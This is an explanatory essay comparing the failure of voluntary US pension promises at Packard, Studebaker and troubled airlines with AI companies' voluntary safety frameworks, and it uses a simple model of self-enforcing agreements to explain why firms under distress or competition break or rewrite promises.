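# Why voluntary corporate promises fail under financial stress, and what that implies for AI lab commitments

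## What makes a corporate promise voluntary, and why compare pensions with AI safety?

A corporate promise is voluntary if no law requires the firm to make it, or if the firm may lawfully weaken or end it. Private pensions in the United States rested largely on such promises until 1974, when Congress passed the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA). By then many workers had lost pensions they were counting on, most famously after the carmaker Studebaker closed its largest plant in 1963. The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), the federal insurer of private pensions, traces the law partly to that closure.

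Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI systems have voluntarily promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, to apply safeguards and, in some cases, to stop work until the safeguards exist. These promises differ from pension promises in who the promise-holder is, meaning the person or group that loses if the firm breaks its word. A pension promise protects a worker who knows the employer and has a claim to a definite sum, while a safety promise protects the public, most of whom have no dealings with the company.

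Pension promises and AI safety promises are useful to compare because their timing is similar. A firm benefits from either promise straight away, for example through labor peace or the confidence of customers and governments. The burden of keeping it comes years later, perhaps under different managers and in a weaker company. American pensions provide several decades of evidence on what firms did at that point, while AI companies have been making safety promises for about three years.

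### How a pension promise works

The pensions that failed were mostly defined benefit plans. These plans pay a specified monthly sum at retirement, usually either a percentage of salary or a flat dollar amount for each year of service (Congressional Research Service, *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC)*, 2026). For example, a factory worker who retires after 30 years under a plan that pays $1.50 a month for each year of service receives 30 × $1.50, or $45 a month for life.

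That formula sets what the worker should receive, but it doesn't set aside any money. Funding means paying into a separate trust in advance, so that the money exists when the worker retires. If this worker draws $540 a year for 15 years, the payments total $8,100. A trust that earns 4 percent a year needs roughly $6,000 on the day of retirement to cover them. If it holds only $4,000 for this worker, the plan is underfunded by $2,000.

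Shortfalls like this could arise even if nobody skipped a payment. If the employer set up the plan when the worker had already served 20 years, and gave credit for all of them, two thirds of the eventual pension, $30 of the $45, would come from years in which nobody had saved for it. The cost of that credit is the plan's past-service liability, and employers commonly spread the payments over decades. Raising the benefit rate also adds to this liability. An increase from $1.50 to $2 adds $15 a month to a 30-year pension, and most of that is for years already worked.

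Who bears the loss also depends on vesting and plan termination. Vesting is the point after which workers keep the right to a pension even if they leave the firm. Under a plan that vests after ten years, someone who quits in the ninth gets nothing. Plan termination is the formal end of a plan, when its assets go to the members in whatever order of priority applies. If retirees come first and use up the fund, there may be nothing left in it for a 55-year-old worker with long service and a vested right.

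Unions bargained for many of these pensions, often giving up wages in exchange, and could enforce a plan's terms while it ran. Funding and guaranteeing the pensions, however, was voluntary. No law made the employer set aside the full cost of past service, and there was no backstop (an arrangement that protects the promise-holder when the firm cannot or will not perform). The United Auto Workers was strong enough to win pensions but had not been able to make them safe. According to *The Most Glorious Story of Failure in the Business* (Wooten, 2001), the end of an earlier plan at the carmaker Packard persuaded the union's president, Walter Reuther, that members needed protection against default, and in the early 1960s the union worked out a proposal for "pension reinsurance."

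### What an AI company promises

An AI company's safety framework is its published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the research group that first proposed such policies, lists twelve companies that have one. Nine of the policies give conditions for holding back a release, eight give conditions for halting development, and all twelve provide for later changes to the policy.

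Most frameworks center on the if-then commitment. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay release or development if it needs time to build them. This form is attractive because people who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does.

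Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), one way for a model to reach the "Critical" level in hacking is to find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

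That commitment faced its first serious test in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an upcoming model, and was pausing internal work on it that did not meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in one stage of training for its latest models, with the largest planned run still on hold. The company also attributed the slowdown to a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, and acknowledged "great cost and delays" to its research. A voluntary promise can therefore change what a company does, even at real expense, but this example covers only a matter of weeks, while a pension promise has to last for decades.

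### How hard a promise is to escape

Promises differ in what a firm must do to get out of them. The table runs from the easiest to escape to the hardest.

| Type of promise | How the firm gets out | What getting out costs |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Stops acting on it | Criticism |
| Revisable policy | Publishes a new version | Criticism, and usually an explanation |
| Contract with an exit clause | Meets the condition in the clause | Whatever the clause sets, which may be nothing |
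| Contract without an exit clause | Breaches it, buys its way out or goes bankrupt | Damages, a negotiated price or the firm itself |
| Statutory duty | Qualifies for an exception or gets the law changed | Penalties if it does neither |

Before 1974, the typical pension was a contract under which the employer owed contributions while the plan ran. The plan's terms commonly let the employer end it and limited members' claims to whatever the trust then held. The promise of $45 a month to our worker was therefore firm only for as long as the employer chose to continue the plan. An annuity from an insurance company is closer to what most people understand by a pension for life, because the insurer has no right to cancel it. Under current law, an employer that ends a fully funded plan may buy such annuities for its members, as the Congressional Research Service describes. An employer with an underfunded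 plan now has a statutory duty and must prove financial distress before it can end the plan.

AI frameworks sit higher up the table, among the revisable policies. In the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic calls its safety framework "voluntary" and "a living document," and the changelog lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Some of the changes tightened the policy. According to Anthropic (2026), in April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has an oversight role, the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports. But Anthropic can use the same freedom to loosen the policy. Some of the policy's material belongs in the first row of the table, since Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public goals and "not hard commitments."

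The law now covers some AI safety commitments. METR quotes California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large AI developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risks. Anthropic and OpenAI have responded by keeping their legal and voluntary commitments in separate documents. Anthropic has a compliance framework for the statute and keeps the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal obligations in California and the European Union, while its Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond them. The statutory duty makes a company's framework much more binding than a press release, but much less binding than a pension formula the employer cannot change, because the company largely wrote the thresholds and safeguards it must follow.

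On this ordering, the old pension was the stronger promise. It was backed by a contract and often a union, yet it failed badly enough that Congress intervened. This supports only cautious conclusions about AI, because the table measures how easily a firm can escape a promise, which is weak evidence of whether it will want to. The firm's finances also matter, since a rich company may honor a casual statement for years and a bankrupt one may default on a binding contract.

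### Four ways to fail

Sometimes the firm cannot pay. The worker is owed $45 under the formula, but the trust is empty and the company has no money to add. Money set aside earlier or an insurer would help the worker, but a stricter contract would not. The nearest equivalent for an AI company is running short of the staff, computing power or time that its promised safeguards need. OpenAI, for example, estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

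In other cases the firm could keep its promise but doesn't. The clearest admissions from AI labs concern small matters. Reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. It judged the risk minimal, which seems fair. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that rushing made the tests worse.

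That last step is close to another kind of failure, in which the firm rewrites the promise and never breaches it, because it always complies with the version in force. Fortune (2025) reported such a change at OpenAI, which had earlier said it would release nothing above "medium" risk and now said it would consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate safeguards. This contrast slightly overstates the change. As the Carnegie Endowment quotes it, the old limit applied to a model's score after mitigation, so a highly capable model with good enough safeguards could have passed before as well. A new clause about rivals, discussed below, loosened the policy more clearly. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it gave up the unconditional commitment, still in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's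 RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, describes this rewrite as substantial.

Finally, a promise may be too vague for anyone to break. Pensions rarely had this problem. Anyone with the worker's service record can multiply 30 years by $1.50 and see that a check for $40 is a default, because $45 is owed. AI companies' promises can't be checked with a calculation like this. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in great detail in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or what safeguards will then be necessary. Some of this vagueness honestly reflects how young the science of testing is, but it leaves outsiders with little to check.

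Even a fairly precise commitment leaves room for interpretation, as the Astra episode shows. OpenAI had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate controls. It then paused the work that fell short of its new controls and let some Astra training continue. It probably kept its word, if listing the stricter controls counts as specifying them and if "cannot rule out" is weaker than "has reached." A critic could dispute both points, and because the policy is voluntary, no court or regulator is responsible for deciding.

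### Distress and competition

Firms break or rewrite promises under two kinds of strain that are easy to confuse. A firm is in financial distress when it struggles to pay its debts or may not survive. Competitive pressure is the disadvantage a firm faces, even a solvent one, when it keeps a promise its rivals do not keep. One can lead to the other, as when a manufacturer with heavy pension costs loses sales to a newer firm that has no retirees. But the remedies differ. A reserve fund or an insurer can help with distress, but does little for a healthy company that fears falling behind. The obvious remedy in that case is a rule that binds its rivals too.

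Pension law and AI frameworks treat these strains in nearly opposite ways. To end an underfunded plan today, an employer must meet one of four tests, according to the Congressional Research Service: it is liquidating; it is reorganizing and could not survive the process with the plan in place; it cannot pay its debts on time unless the plan ends; or its pension costs have become unreasonably burdensome solely because its workforce has shrunk. All four concern the employer's own condition, so a solvent company cannot drop its pensions merely because its competitors offer none.

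OpenAI, by contrast, reserves the right to adjust its safeguards when another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. This right does not depend on OpenAI's own finances. The company must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce it publicly and remain more protective than the rival, but it makes each of those judgments itself.

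Competition is not an excuse under pension law, but there is a real argument for making it one in AI. Our retired worker receives the full $45 a month whatever other employers do. The public, however, benefits less from one company's caution if another company releases an equally dangerous model without safeguards, which is roughly the reason OpenAI gives for its clause. This argument is weaker for dangers that grow with the number of unsafe models in use, because a second unsafe model still adds to the harm.

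The obligations also differ in kind. A pension is a debt that anyone with the money can pay, so an insurer can take over when an employer fails. Nobody can go back and run a safety test that a company skipped before release. Pension history is therefore more useful for understanding how firms behave under strain than for finding ways to make up the loss when they break a promise. For both pensions and AI safety, the question is why companies kept their promises once doing so became costly. They may have already set the money aside, the people they made the promise to may have had the power to enforce it, the law may have prevented them from backing out, or the promise may have depended only on the continued goodwill of the people in charge.

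## How did Packard and Studebaker workers lose their pensions?

Workers at the carmakers Packard and Studebaker lost pensions because their plans ended decades before the employer was due to finish paying for them. The Packard plan ended in 1958 and the Studebaker plan in 1964. The two companies had merged in 1954, so the same corporation was responsible for both plans, and it still existed after both had ended. Wooten, who reconstructed the two cases from archives, attributes the losses to how the employer and union paid for the pensions and to the terms on which a plan could end.

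### Why the plans were short of money

The plans started out in debt because they credited workers for years worked before the plans existed. In 1950 the pension was $1.50 a month for each year of service, including those earlier years. The employer committed to paying off this past-service liability over 30 years. As with a mortgage, the early payments go mostly to interest. At 4 percent, a $1,000 liability costs about $58 a year for 30 years, and $40 of the first payment is interest. After five years of paying on time, the employer still owes about $900.

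Tax law ruled out paying the whole debt at once, because employers could generally deduct no more than 10 percent of the initial past-service cost from their taxable income in any one year. At 4 percent interest, an employer that paid the full 10 percent every year would have cleared the debt in about 13 years. A plan that began in 1950 and never raised its benefits would have been fully funded in about 1963, the year Studebaker closed its plant in South Bend, Indiana. The tax limit therefore explains why a new plan could not be fully funded from the start, but not why payments would be spread over 30 years.

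The longer schedule suited both the company and the union. A contribution of $58 a year pays off $1,000 of past service over 30 years, but only about $470 over ten. For the same yearly cost to the company, the United Auto Workers (UAW) could therefore win its older members about twice the credit for past work. Most of those members would retire long before the company's last payment was due, and they cared more about the size of the monthly check than about the funding schedule.

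Then the benefit went up. Each bargaining round brought an increase, and by 1955 the rate was $2.25 a month for each year of service, half as much again as in 1950. Each raise also covered years already worked. In the example above, the employer has reduced its $1,000 debt to about $900 after five years. Raising the rate by half adds roughly $500, which leaves it owing $1,400, even though it has never missed a payment. (This ignores deaths, retirements and service since 1950, which would change the figure but not the direction.)

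An underfunded plan could pay monthly pensions as long as the company kept building cars and contributing. Workers lost benefits to the shortfall only if the plan ended, which was most likely when the company was in trouble.

### Packard, 1958

The merger did not rescue Packard. Its car production in Detroit ended in 1956, when the whole corporation nearly collapsed. By then the corporation had combined the two workforces' pension plans. The joint plan owed pensions to thousands of former Packard workers, and the only car sales left to fund them were of those Studebaker's workers built in South Bend.

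Managers split the merged plan along the old company lines and then ended the Packard half. According to Wooten, they relied on the Studebaker workers' interest in keeping the money. Anything a joint fund paid to Packard retirees in Detroit would have left less for pensions in South Bend. The UAW represented both groups, so the default set some of its members against others when it might have united them against the company. Only the Studebaker members still had jobs and could strike.

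When the Packard plan ended, it held $9.6 million against about $27 million in promised benefits, or roughly 36 cents for each dollar promised. Under the settlement, people who had already retired received 85 percent of their pensions. Some of the others received about $43 for each year of service, and the rest received nothing. For a worker with 20 years at Packard, that came to about $860. At the 1955 rate, those 20 years would have earned a pension of $45 a month for life, so the payment equaled about 19 months of that pension.

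The pension plans really were short of money, so the split was not simply a trick. If the plans had stayed together, Packard's retirees would have kept drawing from the joint fund, and Studebaker's workers would probably have lost even more when their own plant closed. The split shifted more of the loss onto Packard's workers, whom the company no longer needed.

### Studebaker's good year

In 1959 the corporation had a good year and a successful new compact car, the Lark. This was its best chance to put more money into the South Bend pension fund. Instead, the company and the union agreed to raise benefits again and to postpone the date for paying off the past-service liability from 1985 to 1989.

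The target date for full funding moved from 1985, 30 years after the 1955 increase, to 1989, 30 years after the 1959 increase. On paper, the plan was therefore still 30 years from full funding, just as it had been in 1955. The extension also kept down the yearly cost of the 1959 increase.

The union made this bargain only a year after the Packard default, so it knew that a pension plan could fail. It may have agreed partly because members close to retirement gained. They would collect the higher pension soon and, as it turned out, were first in line if the plan failed. The risk fell mostly on workers in their forties and fifties, who would have to wait longer. The union was also trying to keep wages and benefits in line across the car industry. If it had accepted less at Studebaker, members there would have noticed the worse pension but not the added safety.

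### The closure and the ranking

When Studebaker closed its South Bend plant in December 1963, its pension plan was at least $15 million short, with about 25 years of payments remaining. An employer paying off a debt over 30 years at 4 percent interest still owes about nine tenths of the original amount at that stage.

The plan formally ended later than many accounts suggest. PBGC dates both the closure and the termination to 1963, but testimony at a Senate Finance Committee hearing on pension insurance (*Federal Reinsurance of Private Pension Plans*, 1966) dates the termination to November 1, 1964.

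Each worker's share depended on a clause in the plan that ranked its members. The fund had to cover the full cost of each rank's pensions before any money went to the rank below.

| Rank | Who was in it | Approximate number | What they received |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Retired workers, and workers over 60 who qualified to retire | 3,600 | Their full pensions |
| Second | Younger workers with vested rights | 4,000 | About 15 percent of the value of their pensions |
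| Last | Workers without vested rights | Thousands | Nothing |

A rough calculation shows the effect of the ranking. The first group lost nothing, and the unvested had no right that counted toward the shortfall, so almost all of the missing $15 million came out of the second group's pensions. If $15 million was 85 percent of what those workers had earned, their rights were worth about $17.6 million and the fund had about $2.6 million left for them. That averages about $660 for each of the 4,000 workers, in place of pension rights worth about $4,400.

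A one-year difference in age could determine whether a worker kept a full pension or lost most of it. Two vested workers who had done the same work for 30 years, one aged 60 and the other 59, had each earned $67.50 a month under the same formula, even at the 1955 rate. The 60-year-old qualified to retire and received all of it for life, while the 59-year-old received the equivalent of about $10 a month.

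Vesting was worth so little because it did not give workers higher priority for payment if the plan ended. It instead stopped the employer from saving money by dismissing people shortly before they retired. Earlier vesting would not have helped either. If the plan had vested every worker after one year, the same $2.6 million would have been split among several thousand more people, and each person's share would have fallen below 15 percent.

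The ranking was reasonable in that a man of 70 could not go back to the assembly line to replace a lost pension, while a man of 35 could still earn another. That reasoning is much weaker for a 55-year-old with decades at Studebaker, who had just lost his job and had little time left to build a second pension. Dividing the fund in proportion to what each person had earned would have cut the retirees' checks and given the vested workers far more than 15 percent. The Packard settlement had shifted the split slightly that way, since its retirees gave up 15 percent, but the Packard fund was so short of money that its workers still fared worse overall than Studebaker's.

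### A default without a bankruptcy

Studebaker stayed in business after 1963 and kept building cars in Canada until 1966. By 1963 it had also bought profitable businesses outside the car industry, including makers of electric generators and of the oil additive STP. The shareholders kept these businesses because the plan's members had a claim only on the pension fund.

The corporation's car business had been losing money heavily, and a $15 million bill might have put the rest of the company at risk. But it could have paid over many years, as it had always intended to do. Nobody had to work out whether the company could afford to make up the shortfall, because no law made its ability to pay relevant. The plan's own terms let the company leave the shortfall unpaid, and would have done so even if it had been profitable.

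The archive supports neither bankruptcy nor theft as the cause, but popular accounts often obscure this. EBSCO's *Studebaker Announces Plans to Abandon U.S. Auto Production*, a reference article, says workers lost their benefits "when the company shut down," although Studebaker shut down only its American car manufacturing. *ERISA's mid-life crisis* (2014), a trade article from BenefitsPRO, says more than 4,000 workers saw their pensions "go up in smoke" and adds that "abuses had occurred before," which makes the case sound like one more abuse. About 3,600 people received full pensions, and about 4,000 received a small part of theirs. The figure of 4,000 leaves out thousands of others who received nothing.

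The mistake matters because each version of the story points to a different remedy. The South Bend workers needed more money in the fund beforehand, a claim on the surviving corporation, or someone else to make up the difference. Stricter auditing and criminal penalties, which guard against theft, would not have helped them because the managers followed the funding schedule. Moving pensioners ahead of banks and suppliers in the line of creditors would not have helped either, because no bankruptcy court divided up the company.

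### The union's answer

The UAW chose the last of these. It proposed pension reinsurance, under which plans would pay premiums into a common fund that would cover the benefits of any plan that ended short of money. The idea was already circulating in Washington before the South Bend plant closed. McGill (1970), in *Guaranty Fund for Private Pension Obligations*, found its earliest formal statement in a provisional report that a presidential committee on pensions gave Kennedy in late 1962. The committee recommended serious study of insurance for terminated plans, and McGill thought the suggestion had come from the UAW.

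The closure gave the union an example to support its proposal. In August 1964, eight months after the plant shut, Senator Vance Hartke of Indiana, Studebaker's home state, introduced the first bill in Congress to insure private pensions. He introduced a second bill in 1965, and the union's president, Walter Reuther, testified at the hearing on it in August 1966.

Wooten concludes that Studebaker became the symbol of pension reform because the union was ready to make it one. The comparison with Packard supports him. Packard's workers had lost more, under the same corporation and with the same union, but their case produced no bill in Congress. PBGC, in its own short history, gives more weight to the shock itself, which it says had a powerful effect on policymakers and the public. The two explanations are compatible, since someone has to turn a shock into a proposal. Even with a vivid case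 and a prepared union, Congress took another decade to act.

Hartke's first bill closely fitted the South Bend case. It would have insured benefits lost when an employer stopped operations at one or more facilities, even if the company had not gone bankrupt. Employers would have needed the insurance to claim the tax deduction for pension contributions, which few could afford to give up. The most a worker could receive was $500 a month or half the worker's average wage in the five best-paid years, whichever was lower. For someone who had averaged $400 a month in those years, the limit was $200, well above any pension a Studebaker worker was likely to have earned.

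The bill's drafters could also see how people might abuse the insurance. A failing company and its union could agree, in the plant's last year, to double the pension. The company would never pay for the increase, the workers could only gain, and the insurer would have to cover it. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. To counter it, the bill required a plan to be insured for three years before its members could collect. Any change that significantly increased a plan's unfunded debt counted as a new plan with its own three-year wait, so a raise agreed in the final year would have been uninsured. Studebaker's 1959 increase came about five years before the plan ended and would have qualified had the program existed.

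Other hazards were harder to prevent through a bill's wording. The Bureau of the Budget, the White House office that reviewed proposed legislation, listed several in a letter to the Senate Finance Committee in August 1966. The second bill capped the premium for insuring against a plant closure at 1 percent of a plan's unfunded obligations. The Bureau asked whether such a low premium would lead companies with better-funded plans to contribute less, since the insurance would remove the pressure to build up reserves. Insuring Studebaker's $15 million shortfall would have cost at most $150,000 a year, while paying it off over 30 years at 4 percent would have cost about $870,000 a year. A company that expected the insurer to pay in the end would have had a strong incentive to buy the insurance and leave the shortfall unfunded.

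The Bureau also objected that every plan would pay the same rate, however likely it was to fail, so managers would gain nothing by correcting the weaknesses that lead to default. It doubted that the program could support itself, and feared that the bill's provision letting the insurance fund borrow from the Treasury would lead to demands for an outright subsidy. One default on the scale of Studebaker's would have used up a year's maximum premiums on $1.5 billion of unfunded pension promises. If the money ran out, the bill would have put retirees and those at normal retirement age first, then people who had reached early retirement, then workers over 45, then workers over 40. A 55-year-old from South Bend would therefore have ranked behind the same people as he did under Studebaker's plan.

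The bill also gave the insurer no way to recover its losses from the employer. A solvent corporation could have closed a plant, passed its pension debt to the insurance fund and kept its other businesses, as Studebaker had kept its own. The three-year wait would not have prevented this, because it was aimed at last-minute increases in benefits. The Bureau came close to identifying the problem when it warned that the government might have to cover losses caused by poor management or changes in corporate structure. It thought insurance was worth exploring but recommended that Congress delay the bill until there was enough data to set premiums accurately.

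Pension professionals were harsher, and according to McGill they generally thought the program was not technically feasible. They objected particularly to its promise to cover losses when a plan had to sell investments to pay benefits. They also objected to its weak protection against adverse selection, which occurs when those most likely to claim are the most eager to insure. Hartke made concessions in a third bill in 1967, which dropped the cover for investment losses, made participation compulsory and let the government withdraw protection from a plan whose founders had expected it to end within five years.

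The more important change that year was a bill from Senator Jacob Javits of New York that combined pension insurance with minimum standards for vesting and funding. McGill regarded it as the first bill to reflect the fact that insuring pensions would not work without such standards. It required employers to pay off unfunded liabilities within 30 years, or 40 for plans that already existed. Studebaker had already been funding its plan at least that quickly when it closed the plant.

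## Why does a firm under pressure break promises it meant to keep?

A firm can make a promise sincerely and later find that keeping it is no longer profitable. Studebaker, for example, contributed to its pension plan on schedule until it closed the plant. Economists explain such reversals with the theory of self-enforcing agreements, which deals with promises that no court or regulator enforces. The basic rule, stated in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980), is that a party stops keeping its promise only if the immediate gain from stopping exceeds what its expected gains from continuing are worth today.

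Later work applied this rule to ordinary business. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) treats the loss of future sales as what keeps a seller honest. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) shows that a change in ownership can alter each side's temptation to break an informal agreement, whether within or between firms.

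### The condition for keeping a promise

Suppose trust is worth b a year to a firm because it brings loyal workers, customers or lenders. Keeping the promise costs c a year. If the firm breaks the promise, it stops paying c immediately but permanently loses the trust from the following year. It may also pay a one-time penalty, L.

The value a firm places on future profit depends on two numbers, d and p. A dollar that is certain to arrive next year is worth d dollars today, and the firm survives each year with probability p. A dollar of next year's profit is therefore worth dp today, a dollar from the year after is worth (dp)², and so on.

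A firm that always keeps its promise earns b − c every year it survives. The present value of those earnings is

(b − c) + dp(b − c) + (dp)²(b − c) + … = (b − c) / (1 − dp).

A firm that breaks its promise today still has this year's trust, because nobody has reacted yet, so it gets b − L and nothing afterwards. Keeping the promise is at least as good if (b − c) / (1 − dp) ≥ b − L, which rearranges to

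**c ≤ dpb + (1 − dp)L.**

The right-hand side is the highest yearly cost at which the firm keeps its promise. For example, if b = 10, c = 7 and d = 0.95, with money in millions of dollars and no penalty, a healthy firm with a 99 percent chance of surviving each year has a limit of $9.4 million. It therefore keeps a promise that costs $7 million a year. Keeping the promise is worth about $50 million to the firm, compared with $10 million for breaking it.

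If the firm's market collapses and its yearly chance of survival drops to 60 percent, the limit falls to 5.7 and the firm breaks the promise, even though the cost of the promise and the yearly value of trust haven't changed. Keeping its word is now worth only $7 million, because the firm probably won't survive long enough to benefit. The firm starts to break the promise when its chance of survival falls below about 74 percent. At 60 percent, a penalty of about $3 million would be enough to make the firm keep the promise, because breaking it would then also be worth only $7 million.

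Distress breaks only promises that cost between 5.7 and 9.4, which the firm had good reason to keep when it made them. A promise that cost 5 would have survived the collapse, and one that cost 9.5 would have failed even in good times.

Competitive pressure raises c, the yearly cost of keeping the promise. Suppose the firm is healthy again, with a 99 percent chance of surviving the year, but a rival drops the same promise and starts to win the firm's customers. Including those lost sales, keeping the promise costs 10 a year, which is above the limit of 9.4, so the firm breaks it.

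| Firm | Yearly chance of survival | Yearly cost of the promise | Highest cost it will bear | Outcome with no penalty | Penalty that restores the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 99% | 7 | 9.4 | Kept | None needed |
| In distress | 60% | 7 | 5.7 | Broken | About 3 |
| Healthy, under competitive pressure | 99% | 10 | 9.4 | Broken | 10 |

The healthy firm needs the larger penalty because it expects to save the cost for many years, and the failing firm for only a few. If competition pushed the cost up to 11, the penalty would have to be about $27 million. One-time fines therefore work poorly against competitive pressure. A fine that recurs for as long as the breach continues would work better, as would a rule that also binds the rival and brings the cost back down to 7.

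The calculation also assumes that lost trust never returns. If it returned after two years, even the healthy firm in the first row would do slightly better by breaking its promise, making about $52 million instead of the $50 million it would make by keeping it. If trust took three years to return, the firm would keep its promise.

A firm also has less reason to keep a promise to people who can't hurt it by withdrawing their trust. Retired workers have no labor to withhold, so a firm loses little by disappointing them unless its current workers or customers are watching. Packard's former employees had no such leverage once their plant had closed, and neither does most of the public that AI safety promises protect.

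### Why a penalty means little to a failing firm

A penalty deters a firm only if the firm expects to pay it. Suppose the distressed firm in the example would pay a year after the breach, and only if it was still in business. It would then value each dollar of the penalty at 57 cents, so the penalty needed to deter it would rise from about $3 million to $5.3 million. If a lawsuit delayed payment by three years, the penalty would have to be about $16 million. Even with a three-year delay, the healthy firm would value each dollar of the penalty at 83 cents.

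Insolvency makes fines a weaker deterrent. Shareholders can lose no more than they have invested, so if the company already owes more than it owns, a fine takes money from its other creditors and nothing from the shareholders. Doubling the fine would not change the shareholders' decision. A promise backed by money already in a pension trust does not depend on the threat of a fine.

### Airline workers and the threat of default

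Airlines offer a good test of this account, because many of them came close to failure and their employees had very different amounts at stake. *Negotiating with Labor under Financial Distress* (Benmelech, Bergman and Enriquez, 2012) covers 12 American airlines and 46 pension plans between 1992 and 2006. If an airline ended an underfunded plan, the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC) would take it over but pay pensions only up to a limit, which was $30,978 a year for a 60-year-old in 2006. Anyone who expected a larger pension stood to lose part of it.

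The researchers predicted that wage cuts would be largest where the airline was short of cash, the plan was underfunded, and the employee earned more than one and a half times the insured maximum. They used a triple-difference comparison, which separates the combined effect of all three conditions from the effect of any one or two. They found that airlines cut the wages of employees facing all three conditions by 9.3 to 11.2 percent relative to their peers, or roughly $12,000 to $17,000 a year.

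Well-paid employees may have taken larger cuts because they had more to give up. To check this, the researchers looked at 50 airlines without defined benefit plans, where high-paid groups took no such cuts when cash ran short. The comparison is imperfect because these airlines were on average less than a tenth the size of the others. A stricter comparison, between groups of employees within the same airline in the same year, produced a similar estimate of 9.2 percent, although the result was no longer statistically significant under some definitions of underfunding. With only 12 airlines, the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but the pattern is hard to explain without the pension threat.

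Delta shows the pattern within one company. Before Delta entered bankruptcy in 2005, its pilots, who earned an average of $209,330 in 2004, accepted a 32.5 percent wage cut. Its other employees, whose pensions were mostly insured, accepted a 10 percent cut. Delta still ended the pilots' pension plan in 2006.

In the simple condition, a firm either keeps its promise or breaks it. These results show that once default becomes believable, a firm can also get concessions from the promise-holder in return for keeping its promise. Workers who give up a tenth of their wages to protect their pensions have lost part of what the company promised them, even if it never misses a pension payment. Benmelech and colleagues do not claim that airlines underfunded their plans to gain this power, but they cite Ippolito (1985), who argued that some firms underfund deliberately to discourage unions from making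 demands that could endanger the company.

### What firms give up when they have to pay

Distress can also raise the cost of keeping a promise. When a firm that cannot easily borrow pays a dollar into its pension fund, it must give up something worth more than a dollar. Rauh (2004), in *Pensions, corporate finance, and public policy*, measured this using the American funding rules, under which the required contribution rises sharply at certain levels of underfunding. Two firms with similar prospects could therefore owe very different amounts. Capital spending fell as required contributions rose, even after allowing for the possibility that firms with weak pension plans also had fewer good investments to make. The effect was clearest among firms that had difficulty raising money.

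Bakke and Whited (2012), in *Threshold Events and Identification*, reexamined the published version of this work and traced its result to a small group of heavily underfunded firms. That is a good reason not to apply the finding to companies in general, but it matters less here because heavily underfunded firms are the ones most tempted to stop paying.

British companies seem to have kept their pension promises partly at shareholders' expense. *Pension funding constraints and corporate expenditures*, a study of firms in the FTSE 350 index of large listed companies, found that higher pension contributions went with lower dividends. The link grew stronger after a 2004 law tightened the funding requirements, leaving companies less choice.

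### Breaking promises without distress

Takeovers show that firms also break promises when they have plenty of money. *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers* (Shleifer and Summers, 1988) starts from the many promises that firms never write down. For example, a company may pay young workers less than the value of what they produce, on the understanding that it will pay them more later. Shareholders benefit from such arrangements only if workers believe in them, so shareholders appoint managers who will keep their word even when that hurts profits.

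A hostile takeover, which the target's managers oppose, can remove those managers. The new owner never made the promises and may plan to resell the company, so the workers' trust may be worth less to the new owner than it was to the old management. If that trust is worth 7 a year instead of 10, the highest cost the healthy firm in the example will bear to keep a promise falls from 9.4 to 6.6, so it breaks the promise that costs 7.

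Shleifer and Summers think managers often honor an expectation because they believe it is right, and not only out of calculation. As a sign of this, they point out that after the high inflation of the late 1970s, most defined benefit plans raised the pensions they were paying, although no contract required it. The condition above leaves out this kind of honesty, so it predicts too many broken promises. But such honesty depends on who the managers are, and a company can replace them.

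"Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers" takes as its main case the investor Carl Icahn's 1985 takeover of Trans World Airlines (TWA). The paper estimates that wage concessions from TWA's unions saved about $200 million a year, worth $800 million in present value. After subtracting the shares and profit share that employees received in return, it puts the workers' loss at $600 million, about one and a half times the takeover premium (the amount Icahn paid above the earlier market price).

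TWA is a weak example, however, of a firm breaking its promises when it isn't in financial distress. The airline was losing money, it had set its wages when the government still regulated fares and routes, and its old managers were on bad terms with the workforce. Shleifer and Summers acknowledge that the case doesn't strictly fit their theory. Workers lost a great deal after the takeover, but the case doesn't show that the old managers would have protected them.

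Pension surpluses offer cleaner evidence, because a plan with a surplus has more than enough money. If a plan pays 1 percent of final salary for each year of service, a worker with 20 years' service who earns $30,000 today has a right to $6,000 a year. If she expects to earn $50,000 by retirement, she is counting on those 20 years of service to bring her $10,000 a year, and a careful employer will have saved for that larger sum. If the employer ends the plan now, it owes her only the $6,000 pension and may keep what is left. *The Stock Price Response to Pension Terminations* explains that the law entitled firms to surplus assets only after they had terminated the plan. The employer has broken no contract, but the worker has lost $4,000 a year that she had good reason to expect.

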